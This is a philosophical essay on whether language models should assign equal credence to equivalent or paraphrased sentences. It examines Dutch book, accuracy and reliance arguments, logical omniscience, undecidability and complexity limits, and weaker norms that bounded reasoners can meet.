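Several of the accounts above allow a believer to give 0.70 to one wording of a claim and 0.55 to another. They explain how this can happen, but most leave open whether it is acceptable. The three main arguments against it are based on bets, accuracy, and the position of people who rely on the answers.

### Sure loss

The argument from bets goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s. Suppose a share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false.

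1. Someone with credence c in a claim should regard $c as a fair price for a share in it, and should be willing to buy or sell at that price.
2. If the prices that someone regards as fair guarantee a loss, something is wrong with the credences behind them.
3. Two equivalent sentences are either both true or both false.
4. If someone's credences in two equivalent sentences differ, a trader can buy a share in one, sell a share in the other and profit whatever happens.
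5. So there is something wrong with having different credences in equivalent sentences.

In the Fincher case, a trader buys a share from the model at $0.55 under one wording and sells the model a share at $0.70 under the other. If Fincher directed the film, the trader collects $1 on one share and pays out $1 on the other. If he didn't, neither share pays. The trader keeps $0.15 either way. A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book.

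Defenders of the argument usually say that the bets only reveal a fault the model already has, which is that it puts two prices on the same thing. On this view, it doesn't matter that nobody is going to trade with the model or that it has no use for dollars. A person who finds each bet fair might still not accept both together, and would presumably refuse one on seeing them side by side. But refusing one would amount to changing a price, which is what the argument recommends.

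The first premise is easier to resist. A person with little evidence might buy a share only at $0.50 or less, sell only at $0.65 or more, and do nothing in between. Dragonevskiy restates Peter Walley's result that such ranges avoid a sure loss if one coherent set of credences fits inside all of them. Ranges of 0.50 to 0.65 for one wording and 0.60 to 0.75 for the other both contain 0.62, so a trader has no sure profit even though the ranges differ. The argument therefore applies to models that commit to exact numbers, and applies less to a model that gives slightly different ranges for equivalent questions.

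### Accuracy

Another argument is based on accuracy rather than money. If Fincher directed the film, credences of 0.70 and 0.55 in the two wordings have a total squared error of 0.30² + 0.45² = 0.2925. Giving both wordings the average credence, 0.625, reduces the total to 2 × 0.375² = 0.28125. If he didn't direct it, the totals are 0.7925 and 0.78125. The error falls by 0.01125 in both cases, so the model could have been more accurate without knowing more about films.

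This arithmetic supports a norm only if we add three premises to the equivalence of the sentences. The first is that credences are meant to be close to the truth. The second is that squared error, or something like it, measures how far they are from the truth. The third is that it is a mistake to hold a set of credences if some alternative set is sure to be closer to the truth.

We can see why averaging works by plotting the credence in one wording on the horizontal axis and the credence in the other on the vertical axis. The ideal point is (1, 1) if the claim is true and (0, 0) if it is false. The points that give both wordings the same credence form the diagonal between these corners. The model's point, (0.70, 0.55), is off the diagonal, and the nearest point on it is the average, (0.625, 0.625). By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the model's point to either corner is the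 squared distance to the average plus the squared distance from the average to that corner. Averaging removes the first part, so it reduces the squared distance by 2 × 0.075² = 0.01125 whether the claim is true or false.

The same reasoning works for any finite number of claims. Each possible way for the claims to be true or false is a corner of a cube with one dimension per claim. De Finetti showed that the coherent credences are exactly the weighted averages of the corners that are possible. Let q be an incoherent point, π the coherent point nearest to it and w any possible corner. Then

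|π − w|² ≤ |q − w|² − |q − π|²

Moving incoherent credences to the nearest coherent point reduces their squared error by at least the square of the distance moved, whatever turns out to be true. Incoherent credences are also exactly the ones that allow a Dutch book, so the accuracy and Dutch book arguments rule out the same credences.

De Finetti worked with squared error, and in 1998 the philosopher James Joyce based an argument about rational belief on accuracy. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved the result for every continuous proper scoring rule. A rule is proper if people expect to do best by reporting their actual credence. For example, someone with a credence of 0.6 expects a squared error of 0.24 from reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 from reporting 0.65. Under any such rule, for every incoherent set of credences there is a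 coherent set that scores better in every possible case, and no alternative does at least as well as a coherent set in every case. The proof assumes that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the separate claims. Nielsen and Pruss later proved the result without that assumption, according to *Domination and Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), though their proofs still need a continuous rule.

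The restriction to proper rules matters because averaging does not reduce the error if error is measured by plain distance instead of squared distance. The Fincher credences then have a total error of 0.75 if the claim is true and 1.25 if it is false, and so do two credences of 0.625. No other shared credence does better in both cases. However, plain distance is a strange measure of accuracy because it rewards exaggeration. Someone with a credence of 0.6 expects an error of 0.48 from reporting 0.6, but only 0.40 from reporting 1. The restriction to proper rules is therefore a reasonable premise, though not a trivial one.

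The argument also doesn't show that 0.625 is the right credence. Any shared number between about 0.618 and 0.629 improves on the original pair whether the claim is true or false. Giving 0.70 to both wordings does worse than the original pair if the claim is false. A model with more information about cinema would give both wordings a credence close to 1, because Fincher did direct the film.

A lower squared error does not guarantee more correct answers. When Dragonevskiy moved a small model's credences to the nearest coherent ones, which for two paraphrases means averaging them, yes-or-no accuracy on paraphrase pairs fell from 0.500 to 0.468. For example, a model might give a true claim a credence of 0.70 in one wording and 0.20 in the other, so that one of its two answers is right. Replacing both credences with their average, 0.45, lowers the mean squared error but makes both answers wrong,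 because 0.45 is below one half.

### Reliance

Both arguments so far treat the model as a believer. The third argument concerns the user:

1. The user asks a question to find out whether a claim is true.
2. The user's choice between two equivalent wordings has no bearing on whether the claim is true.
3. An answer that the user can rely on should depend only on things that bear on the truth of the claim.
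4. So the answer should not depend on the wording.

Suppose someone will leave their rain jacket at home if a model's credence in a dry day is above 0.6. They could ask "Will it stay dry today?" or "Is today going to be dry?" If the model gives 0.70 to one and 0.55 to the other, whether they take the jacket depends on which wording they happened to use. A user who would rather not carry the jacket could also keep rephrasing the question until the model gave a credence above 0.6.

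This argument doesn't require the model to have beliefs. A kitchen scale that showed a different weight depending on who read it would be a bad scale, whether or not a scale can be irrational. The argument's weak point is its second premise, because wording sometimes carries information.

### Which possibilities count

The arguments from bets and accuracy depend on the two sentences being either both true or both false. The results change if we include the two cases where only one is true. In the table, the trader has sold a share in sentence A at 0.70 and bought one in sentence B at 0.55.

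| What is true | Trader's gain | Squared error with 0.70 and 0.55 | Squared error with 0.625 for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.15 | 0.2925 | 0.28125 |
| Neither | 0.15 | 0.7925 | 0.78125 |
| Only A | −0.85 | 0.3925 | 0.53125 |
| Only B | 1.15 | 0.6925 | 0.53125 |

If it is possible that only A is true, the trader is gambling, and averaging the credences could make them less accurate. When all four combinations of truth values are possible, every pair of credences is coherent, so neither argument rules any out.

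The extra cases are absurd for the two Fincher questions, but less so for "The hall has 1,147 seats" and "The number of seats in the hall is 31 times 37" if one hasn't done the multiplication. Ian Hacking made this point about the betting argument in 1967. A bettor who has not seen that two sentences are equivalent does not knowingly accept a set of bets that is sure to lose.

The same reply works against the argument from accuracy. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, points out that a rational attitude is not the same as an accurate one, or even a provably accurate one. Before anyone had proved Fermat's last theorem, being certain of it would have been accurate but not rational. Likewise, the axiom of choice and Zorn's lemma are equivalent given the other standard axioms of set theory, but before mathematicians proved this equivalence, it seems to have been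 reasonable to trust one more than the other.

One could respond to Hacking by counting as possible anything that might be true as far as the believer is concerned. Robbie Williams has proposed a view of this kind, and Dogramaci objects that nobody could ever violate the resulting norm. Whenever a person's credences looked incoherent, one could say that they had an extra possibility in mind. If a model had credences of 0.70 and 0.55 in the two Fincher sentences, one could say that, as far as the model is concerned, one sentence might be true and the other false. Defenders of the view could answer that someone who has worked through a proof has ruled out the cases that conflict with it, and that if their credences don't change to match, this is a malfunction. But this answer requires a way to tell what a believer has ruled out without simply inferring it from their credences.

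Under Hacking's own proposal, you must be certain of a logical truth if you know that it is one, and if you know that two claims exclude each other, your credence that one or the other is true must be the sum of your credences in each. Dogramaci limits the norms to claims that you have considered or ought to have considered, and makes them depend on what you are in a position to know, not just what you know, since otherwise you could escape them by refusing to draw conclusions. One of the amended norms covers entailment. If you have considered p and q, and can know that p is true only if q is, your credence in q should be at least as high as your credence in p. Applying this in both directions gives a weaker version of the invariance norm. If you have considered two sentences and can know that they are true or false together, you should give them the same credence.

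Some philosophers defend the full norm as a standard for an ideally rational person. David Christensen gives the example of Kelly, who is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger and that she is near one, but is not confident that she is in danger. This is clearly irrational. Christensen thinks that removing every such mistake would produce someone who is certain of all logical truths, because even remote consequences follow by a series of simple steps.

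Dogramaci replies, following Gilbert Harman, that Kelly has to draw the conclusion because she ought to care whether she is in danger, but that people have no duty to draw conclusions that would only clutter their minds. This also suggests a problem with the step-by-step argument. Even if someone cares about the premises and conclusion of a long proof, the lines in between look like clutter until they see where those lines lead. So someone could follow the rules of reasoning perfectly without being an infinitely fast calculator.

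Hacking's reply excuses ignorance, and one may worry that it also excuses laziness. Hacking answered this worry with I. J. Good's theorem that people who expect to act on their beliefs should expect to be no worse off after getting information effortlessly, and better off if it might change what they do. Checking an equivalence is rarely effortless, but when it takes little effort and a lot depends on the result, failing to check is itself a fault.

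Ignorance of an equivalence can therefore excuse different credences in cases of co-referring names and difficult theorems, but not in cases of simple paraphrase or a change of format, where anyone who understands the language can recognize the equivalence. A rough test for a language model is to ask it whether the two sentences are equivalent. If it reliably says yes and still gives them different credences, ignorance of the equivalence can hardly explain the difference.

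A model may have a different excuse if it gets the questions in separate conversations and has no memory between them, because it is then unclear whether it has considered both in the relevant sense. The trader is then dealing with two rows of what Elga and Rayo call an access table. This weakens the criticism of the model as a reasoner, but it doesn't help the hiker with the jacket, who gets only one of the answers.

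### Whether the norms apply to a language model

The argument so far assumes that the model is a believer with an interest in the truth. Hofweber and colleagues ask whether it is, and they distinguish being arational from being irrational. A toaster is arational because norms of rationality don't apply to it. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because the norms apply and the person doesn't meet them. A model with inconsistent credences could be arational or irrational.

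They decide between the two by asking what would make the model's internal states correct. A belief is correct if it is true. There is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't, but if you believe it, your belief is defective because it is false, even if it makes you more confident in the kitchen. So an internal state that represents the world is a belief only if it is supposed to be true.

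By this test, a model that has only been through pre-training, the stage in which it learns to predict text, has no beliefs. Its states are supposed to help it assign the right probabilities to the next token. Hofweber and colleagues allow that it may build a model of the world to do this, but if a simpler, false picture of the world predicted the text better, that picture would serve the purpose. They add that the text, unlike the world people learn from, is full of contradictions, so requiring coherence would conflict with the model's purpose.

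Further training can change this. If the people who rate a chatbot's answers reward truthfulness, the model's internal states then exist partly to produce true answers. Truth becomes part of the standard of correctness for those states, and the argument from accuracy applies to the model as it does to people. Hofweber and colleagues think that a camera could have a similar effect, as could training on text that someone had selected for being true, though not text that just happened to be true.

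This argument is persuasive about purely pre-trained models, but less so about chatbots. Raters can reward only what they believe to be true, as Hofweber and colleagues concede, and they also reward answers for being helpful, concise and elegant. A state that exists to please raters therefore has truth as one aim among several. One could say the same of many human beliefs, so this doesn't show that chatbots are arational. But it does mean that how far norms of rationality apply to a chatbot depends on how its developer trained it.

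Pre-training also affects a chatbot's answers, so a chatbot may be subject to two norms, one to reproduce inconsistent text and one to be truthful. If it gives inconsistent answers, Hofweber and colleagues say, it is hard to tell whether it has violated a norm on beliefs or correctly predicted inconsistent text. They suggest controlling how inconsistent the training text is. In a companion study, Peter Hase and others did this with partly artificial text, and the model's probabilities appeared to track the amount of inconsistency. Hofweber and colleagues take this as a sign that norms of rationality have some effect on models, but a model that had only learned its data well would be expected to show the same pattern.

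### Predicting many authors

A rival view is that a language model doesn't have one set of opinions to make coherent, because it learned from millions of writers who disagree and simulates whoever seems to be writing the text it continues. Dragonevskiy uses a small example to show that an ideal predictor of this kind would violate the invariance norm.

Suppose two authors write equal shares of the training text. The first always asserts a certain claim and the second always denies it. They also differ slightly in style: 60% of the first author's writing is formal, compared with 40% of the second's. This makes the correlation between style and author 0.2. Given a formal prompt, the predictor has to estimate who is writing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is the first author is

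(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

The predictor gives the claim 0.6 if the prompt is formal and 0.4 if it is informal, so a trader can buy at 0.4 and sell at 0.6. Dragonevskiy puts the guaranteed profit at 0.2, which is correct if the trader buys one share and sells one. However, the paper elsewhere limits the trader to one share in total, and buying half a share and selling half earns only 0.1.

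The predictor's task is to forecast the text, and its forecasts are exactly right. If it gave 0.5 in both styles, its expected squared error in forecasting what the author says would rise from 0.24 to 0.25. But as credences in the claim itself, 0.6 and 0.4 have a total squared error of 0.52 whether the claim is true or false, while two credences of 0.5 have a total of 0.50. Changing both to 0.5 therefore makes the credences more accurate but the text predictions worse. Actual training uses a logarithmic score, but the same conflict arises because that is also a proper scoring rule.

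More text and larger models won't remove the conflict, because it exists even for a perfect predictor. Next-token training never compares a model's answers to the same question in two prompts. Dragonevskiy concludes that the training objective needs a penalty for differences between those answers, and proposes an adversary that searches for profitable bets.

The example is highly simplified, and it doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. The predictor's 0.6 is a credence that this writer will assert the claim. This fits the conclusion that purely pre-trained models have no beliefs for the norm to apply to. Someone who extends the simulation view to chatbots could say that further training teaches the model to simulate a particular author, a helpful assistant. That assistant would presumably have one opinion about who directed *Fight Club*, so a model whose answer changed between paraphrases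 of the question would be simulating it badly, whether or not the model itself believed anything.

### When wording is evidence

Dragonevskiy agrees with the objection that the predictor is right to take style into account, but only for the training text. When someone puts a question to a deployed model, they freely choose the language and format, so neither is evidence about whether the claim is true. Nothing in the training objective signals this change to the predictor.

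The strength of this reply depends on how freely the wording is chosen. Suppose a model finds two unsigned notes about a heart drug, only one of which uses a cardiologist's vocabulary. The model could reasonably trust that note more, because people who write that way tend to know about hearts. But if a patient copies the same vocabulary into a question, the model learns something about what the patient has read and nothing about the drug.

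Other cases are less clear. People may ask "Is it true that ...?" more often about rumors than about things they take for granted. If so, the wording is weak evidence that the claim is doubtful, and a model might reasonably lower its credence when a stranger asks the question this way. That reason doesn't apply if a researcher wrote both Fincher questions to compare the answers, because the researcher would have used both wordings whatever the truth was. One way to separate the cases is to imagine that the asker chooses the wording by flipping a coin and the model knows this. If the model's credences would still differ, the difference is not a response to evidence.

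The trader in the Fincher case can count on a profit because the trader decides which wording the model gets and when. If events decided this instead, in a way connected with the truth of the claim, the profit would not be guaranteed. Suppose a person's credence in a claim rises from 0.55 in the morning to 0.70 in the evening because of something they read at lunch. The person has not been irrational. Someone who bought a share from them in the morning and sold it back in the evening would have made $0.15, but could not have counted on it, because what the person read might have lowered their credence instead.

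Wording can also change what a question is about. "Is the prime minister over 60?" probably refers to a different person when asked in Japanese than in English, so a model that gives these word-for-word translations different credences may have understood both correctly. Translating the question about Fincher from English to Japanese doesn't change what it is about, so the credence should stay the same.

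## Why a bounded reasoner cannot meet the full norm

Anyone who speaks the language can see that the two Fincher questions mean the same thing. The full invariance norm is much harder to meet, because it also covers every pair of sentences that can be proved equivalent, including pairs whose proofs nobody has found. A bounded reasoner has limited time and memory, so it will not find all of these proofs. In arithmetic, even a computer with unlimited time and memory cannot meet the norm.

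### Theorems and refutable sentences

Sentences of arithmetic include "31 × 37 = 1,147" and "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". Given some standard axioms that don't contradict each other, a sentence is a theorem if the axioms prove it, and refutable if they prove its negation. Some sentences are neither. Two sentences are provably equivalent if the axioms prove that each implies the other.

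Suppose a program takes any sentence of arithmetic and, after some finite time, outputs a credence. Suppose it also meets two conditions:

1. Provably equivalent sentences get the same credence.
2. "0 = 0" and "0 = 1" get different credences.

This is a lot less than coherence. Condition 2 only asks the program to distinguish a trivial truth from a trivial falsehood. But every theorem is provably equivalent to "0 = 0", because the axioms prove both, and every refutable sentence is provably equivalent to "0 = 1", because the axioms refute both. So if the program gives 0.99 to "0 = 0" and 0.01 to "0 = 1", it gives 0.99 to every theorem and 0.01 to every refutable sentence. We could then build a sorting program that answers "yes" to any sentence with a credence above 0.5 and "no" to any other. It would answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every refutable sentence. (Its answers to the rest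 don't matter.)

No such sorting program can exist. The theorems and the refutable sentences are therefore called recursively inseparable. The proof is a diagonal argument, like those in *Undecidability and Recursive Inseparability*, in which the program is run on a sentence about itself.

1. For any program p, let N(p) be the sentence of arithmetic that means "p, given its own text as input, answers 'no'". Arithmetic can express this because one can code texts and computations as numbers.
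2. Let D be the program that takes the text of any program p, writes down N(p), and repeats whatever the sorting program answers to N(p).
3. Run D on its own text. The sorting program always answers, so D answers too.
4. If D answers "no", then N(D) is true, and the axioms can prove it by going through D's computation step by step. So N(D) is a theorem, and the sorting program answers "yes" to it. But D repeats that answer, so D answers "yes", which is a contradiction.
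5. If D answers "yes", then the same computation proves that D does not answer "no". So N(D) is refutable, the sorting program answers "no" to it, and D answers "no". This is also a contradiction.

Every program that outputs credences must therefore break one of the two conditions. It can keep the first by giving every sentence a credence of 0.5, but then it does not distinguish "0 = 0" from "0 = 1". If it keeps the second, the proof shows how to find a sentence that it gets wrong. When D is built from a real credence program, N(D) is either a theorem with credence 0.5 or less, or a refutable sentence with credence above 0.5.

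Choosing weaker axioms doesn't help. Simpson (2008), in *Notes on Undecidability and Incompleteness*, shows that Robinson's Q, a theory of arithmetic too weak to prove that x + y always equals y + x, is essentially undecidable. This means that for any consistent theory that includes Q, no program can decide which sentences are theorems. (The inseparability proof also works for Q, with a slightly more careful choice of N.)

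Suppose the norm lets credences in provably equivalent sentences differ by up to ε, and let g be the gap between the credences in "0 = 0" and "0 = 1". The credence in every theorem is then within ε of the credence in "0 = 0", and the credence in every refutable sentence is within ε of the credence in "0 = 1". If ε is less than g/2, these two ranges don't overlap, so comparing a credence with the midpoint would still sort theorems from refutable sentences, which no program can do. A program that gives 1 to "0 = 0" and 0 to "0 = 1" therefore can't keep its credences in all provably equivalent sentences within 0.49 of each other. It can meet a tolerance of 0.5 simply by giving 0.5 to every other sentence.

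### A table of all the answers

A real language model accepts inputs only up to some maximum length, so it can receive only finitely many sentences. A program can store any finite table, including one that lists the right credence for each of these sentences, so some program meets the norm for all of them.

This objection is correct and doesn't conflict with the proof. The sentence N(D) has to include the text of D, which includes the whole credence program. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, while a prompt of a million tokens is a few megabytes. The sentence the proof constructs is therefore far too long to fit in a prompt.

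But no single procedure can write a correct table for every length. If one could, a program could sort any sentence by measuring it, writing the table for that length and looking the sentence up, and no such program exists. Even when a correct table exists, there may be no way to verify it. BB(230) is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine (a simple idealized computer) with 230 internal states can take before stopping, if it starts on a blank tape. It is a definite number, so a table with one entry could hold it. However, Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category*, reports that Elliot Glazer has shown that the standard axioms of set theory do not determine its value.

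A literal table would also be too big. With an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 characters, and only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A real reasoner has to compute its answers instead, so the relevant constraint is computing time.

### Certain about everything

Time is a problem even for much simpler sentences, such as those built from basic claims (p, q, r and so on) using only "and", "or" and "not". A program can always check whether two of these sentences are equivalent by writing out a truth table, which has one row for each way of making the basic claims true or false. But a table for n basic claims has 2ⁿ rows, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 claims.

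A bounded reasoner can nevertheless meet the invariance norm in full, and quickly. It can pick one row of the truth table, such as the one in which every letter is true, and give credence 1 to every sentence that is true in that row and 0 to every other sentence. Equivalent sentences then get the same credence because they have the same truth value in every row. The credences obey all the probability axioms, and computing one takes a single pass through the sentence. No trader can be sure of a profit against them, and no other credences are sure to be more accurate, because they are exactly right if the chosen row is the true one.

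The trouble is that someone with these credences is a dogmatist. If p is "It will rain in Lima tomorrow", they are certain that it will. Evidence can't change their mind either. By the usual rule, the new credence in a claim is the old credence in the claim and the evidence together, divided by the old credence in the evidence. If the claim started at 0, the first of these numbers is 0, so the claim stays at 0. If the evidence itself started at 0, the rule gives no answer at all. A model can therefore be perfectly coherent and hopelessly overconfident. (In arithmetic even the dogmatist fails, since picking a side on every sentence without contradicting the axioms would amount to sorting the theorems from the refutable sentences.)

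Using several rows makes the credences less extreme. With ten rows of equal weight, a sentence true in seven of them gets 0.7. This takes ten passes and is still coherent. But any sentence true in all ten rows gets 1, even if it is false in a row that was left out. A credence function is open-minded if it gives 1 only to logical truths and 0 only to contradictions. To be both coherent and open-minded, it must give some weight to each of the 2ⁿ rows.

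### The cost of an open mind

A coherent, open-minded credence function assigns credence 1 to a sentence exactly when the sentence is a tautology, meaning it is true in every row of the truth table. So anyone who can compute the credence can recognize tautologies.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable, and put it in the class P, if some program solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. For example, one row of a truth table in which a sentence is true proves that the sentence can be true. coNP is the class where every "no" has such a proof, as when one row in which a sentence is false proves that it isn't a tautology. Recognizing tautologies is coNP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it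 would give one for every problem in coNP and NP. If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, no program can compute coherent, open-minded credences for all such sentences in polynomial time.

The most even-handed choice is uniform credence, which gives every row the same weight. The credence in a sentence is then the fraction of rows in which it is true, so "p or q" gets 3/4. Computing this exactly requires counting those rows, which seems to be harder still. *Phase Transitions of PP-Complete Satisfiability Problems* studies the problem of deciding whether a formula is true in at least the square root of the total number of rows. For 20 letters, the threshold is 1,024 rows out of about a million, or a uniform credence of about 0.001. This problem is complete for a class called PP, whose hardest problems are very probably harder than those of NP.

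Rough estimates are much easier. A program can pick 10,000 rows at random and see how often the sentence is true, which usually gives the uniform credence to within 0.01, however many letters there are. But sampling can't distinguish a sentence that is true in every row from one that is false in a single row. It also stops working once the reasoner has learned a lot. If the evidence is true in only one row out of 2⁵⁰, a random sample of 10,000 rows will almost certainly miss that row.

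Checking whether someone's existing credences are coherent is hard too. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) starts with an example from Nils Nilsson, in which A has a probability of 0.8, B has 0.3, and "if A then B" has 0.6. These probabilities are incoherent. The conditional here is false only when A is true and B is false, which has a probability of at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the conditional can have a probability of at most 0.5.

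For longer lists of credences, deciding whether they are coherent is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because, if m credences are coherent, some set of at most m + 1 weighted truth-table rows produces them, and a program can check such a set quickly. The problem is hard even if each sentence involves at most two letters, although checking whether such sentences can all be true together is easy. The proof of hardness encodes the problem of coloring a map with three colors. Suppose someone has a credence of 1/3 that each country is red, 1/3 that it is green and 1/3 that it is blue, and is certain that no country has two colors and no two neighbors share a color. These credences are coherent exactly if three colors are enough for the map. If a coloring exists, rotating its colors gives two more, and giving each of the three a weight of 1/3 produces the right credences. Conversely, if the credences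 are coherent, every row with positive weight must give each country exactly one color, because the credences for each country add up to 1 and no country can have two colors. Since neighbors can't share a color, each such row is a correct coloring.

Georgakopoulos and colleagues also restate the problem in a form that amounts to searching for a Dutch book. Even checking that a proposed set of bets is a Dutch book requires a trader to find their own worst outcome, which is also NP-complete in general. So someone with subtly incoherent credences may be safe in practice, because nobody can find the bets that would exploit them.

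### No exponential lower bound

Until October 2026, many researchers would have said that some of these tasks take exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula can be true if it is a long "and" of clauses, each an "or" of three letters or their negations. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant c above 0 such that every method needs 2^(cn) steps for n letters. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow describes how OpenAI refuted it with a method whose running time is roughly

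2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

The O hides a constant factor, but log log n grows more slowly than √log n, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c. The method also counts the rows in which the formula is true, as does the one in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Because the method thereby computes uniform credences for such formulas, we can no longer claim that this takes exponential time in the number of letters.

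This makes little practical difference. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for 65,536 letters is 65,536, the same as for a truth table. Even with 2⁶⁴ letters, the exponent is still three quarters of the number of letters. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the method will ever beat the programs engineers already use. The method also doesn't speed up every problem in NP, because translating a problem such as the traveling salesman into 3-SAT adds too many letters.

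Whether P equals NP is still open. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow points out that the answer might not settle what is feasible. P could equal NP through a method too slow to use, or the two could differ while existing programs work well on the problems people care about. On a related question in algebra, Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI that computing the permanent, a quantity closely tied to counting problems, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. That result does not limit programs that can use other operations, so the hardness of open-minded credence still depends on the assumption that P and NP differ.

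### Obvious steps add up

It is tempting to give up on remote equivalences and require only that people respect the obvious ones. Elga and Rayo show that this doesn't work for anyone with a single set of credences. They say that credences respect an entailment from A to B if cr(A) ≤ cr(B). Now take a chain of sentences A₁, A₂, ..., Aₙ, each of which obviously entails the next. If the credences respect every step, then

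cr(A₁) ≤ cr(A₂) ≤ ... ≤ cr(Aₙ)

and so cr(A₁) ≤ cr(Aₙ), even if nobody could see at a glance that A₁ entails Aₙ.

When each step in a chain is an equivalence, the credences along it must be equal. Someone who thinks a hall has 31 × 37 seats can rewrite this number as 30 × 37 + 37, then as 1,110 + 37, then as 1,147. If no step may change their credence, they must be as confident in the last description as in the first. The same holds for a proof with 10,000 lines. Any proof in arithmetic can be broken into short steps, so a program whose credences respected every such step could separate theorems from refutable sentences, which no program can do.

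If each step may lower a credence by 0.01, a hundred steps can take it from 1 to 0, so certainty at the start of the chain no longer requires certainty at the end. But then a long proof gives no support to its conclusion, even for someone who has checked every line. Elga and Rayo instead give up the assumption that a person has a single set of credences, which is why they use access tables.

Skipper and Bjerring argue in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* that other attempts to weaken the norm run into similar trouble. Daniel Garber restricted the norm to the sentences that matter for the problem at hand, but even a few sentence letters are enough to build tautologies too complicated for anyone to recognize. Replacing classical logic with a weaker logic still requires the reasoner to be omniscient about the weaker logic. If one drops every logical requirement, a reasoner with no logical competence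 can meet the norm.

### Ought implies can

Many philosophers hold that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. If that is right, and no bounded reasoner can treat all equivalent sentences alike while keeping an open mind, then no bounded reasoner is obliged to do so.

This argument excuses an inconsistency only when avoiding it would have taken more computation than the reasoner had. The proofs show that every program fails on some pair of sentences, but the pair can differ between programs, and for any particular pair it is easy to write a program that treats the two sentences alike. A model that changes its answer when the options are labeled with letters could have ignored the letters without searching for a proof.

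A reasoner's abilities also change. Skipper and Bjerring gave proving the Riemann hypothesis and deciding whether P equals NP as examples of what limited humans can't do. Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but no such advance will produce a program that sorts theorems from refutable sentences.

Christensen defends the full norm as an ideal and compares it to perfect chess, which no human can play. Garry Kasparov falls short of perfection but is still a good player. Declan Smithies similarly distinguishes ideal standards of rationality from ordinary ones, which permit Watson to look at the note.

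Dogramaci objects that "ideal" can mean two things. An ideal theory may ignore real limits for convenience, as a physics problem might ignore friction, but convenience is no reason to accept whatever absurd demands the theory then makes. "Ideal" can also mean perfectly obeying every norm of rationality, but, as Dogramaci replied to Christensen, that doesn't require being a limitless calculator. A person could be ideally fast and accurate at counting jellybeans in jars, but nobody is obliged to be. Dogramaci also rejects the chess comparison, because a chess player has to move on every turn, while a believer can leave a question alone.

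That last difference matters less for a language model. The assent ratio assigns the model a credence for any sentence a researcher types in, and a prompt that permits only "yes" or "no" requires the model to answer. Giving 0.5 to every difficult sentence would still violate the norm, because some of those sentences are equivalent to easy ones. But Dogramaci's point about calculation still stands. A model that fails to notice a remote theorem falls short of an ideal, but it hasn't necessarily reasoned badly.

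An unattainable ideal is useful mainly if it lets us compare people who fall short of it. Lyle Zynda and Julia Staffel have both explored coherence as an ideal that credences can approximate more or less closely. But closeness to coherence can't be the only measure, since incoherent credences can be more accurate than coherent ones.

Hacking suggested a standard that takes ability into account. On Skipper and Bjerring's reading, he would blame people only for a Dutch book that a bookie no cleverer than they are could find. Ellery Eells replied that such a bookie won't have noticed an inconsistency that the bettor has missed, so anyone unaware of being incoherent counts as rational. This is a good objection if the bookie has to be as inattentive as the bettor, but it is weaker if the bookie only has to match the bettor's abilities and is actively looking for a profit.

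## Norms a bounded reasoner can meet

A reasoner that cannot treat all equivalent sentences alike can still meet weaker norms. The easiest to state restricts the invariance norm to equivalences that take little computation to recognize.

### Cheap equivalences

Suppose a fast program puts every question into a standard form. It might delete the letters in front of answer options, turn "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" into "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?", and replace "shuts" with "closes". The norm is that a reasoner gives the same credence to any two questions with the same standard form. Any reasoner can meet it by standardizing each question before answering.

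This version avoids the chain argument, in which obvious steps add up to a remote theorem. If one question has the same standard form as a second, and the second has the same form as a third, then all three share that form. The program can therefore directly match any two questions in such a chain.

A bounded reasoner can also recognize some simple logical equivalences. A program can quickly move every "not" inward, cancel double negatives and sort the parts of each "and" and "or" alphabetically. "The lamp and the heater are not both on" and "The lamp is off or the heater is off" then have the same standard form. Applying all the rules of logic would give two sentences the same standard form exactly when they had the same truth table, which no fast program can do unless P equals NP.

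The norm forbids different answers to the two Fincher questions. It permits a credence of 0.9 that a hall has 1,147 seats and 0.4 that it has 31 times 37 seats, although the numbers are equal. The main objection is that the line between forbidden and permitted differences depends on who writes the program, and paraphrase has no sharp boundary. "The shop closes at six" is close to "The shop stops serving at six", which is close to "The last customers leave at six", but the first and third are different claims. A strict rule has to treat two close paraphrases as different claims or treat the first and third sentences as the same claim.

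### A tolerance for each rewording

One response is to allow small differences. Suppose each rewording may shift a credence by at most 0.005. A model starts with a credence of 0.75 in a claim, and a researcher rewords the claim 100 times, each time lowering the credence by the full amount. The model ends up at

0.75 − 100 × 0.005 = 0.25

No single step breaks the norm, but the model's probability for the claim falls from 75% at the first wording to 25% at the last. If all 101 wordings are equivalent, a trader can make 50 cents per share by betting on the first and last wordings, but only half a cent by betting on neighboring ones.

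A tolerance therefore blocks the chain argument, because respecting every step no longer forces the two ends to match, but it also permits large differences between them. With a smaller tolerance, the same drift only takes a longer chain, such as 1,000 rewordings at 0.0005 per step.

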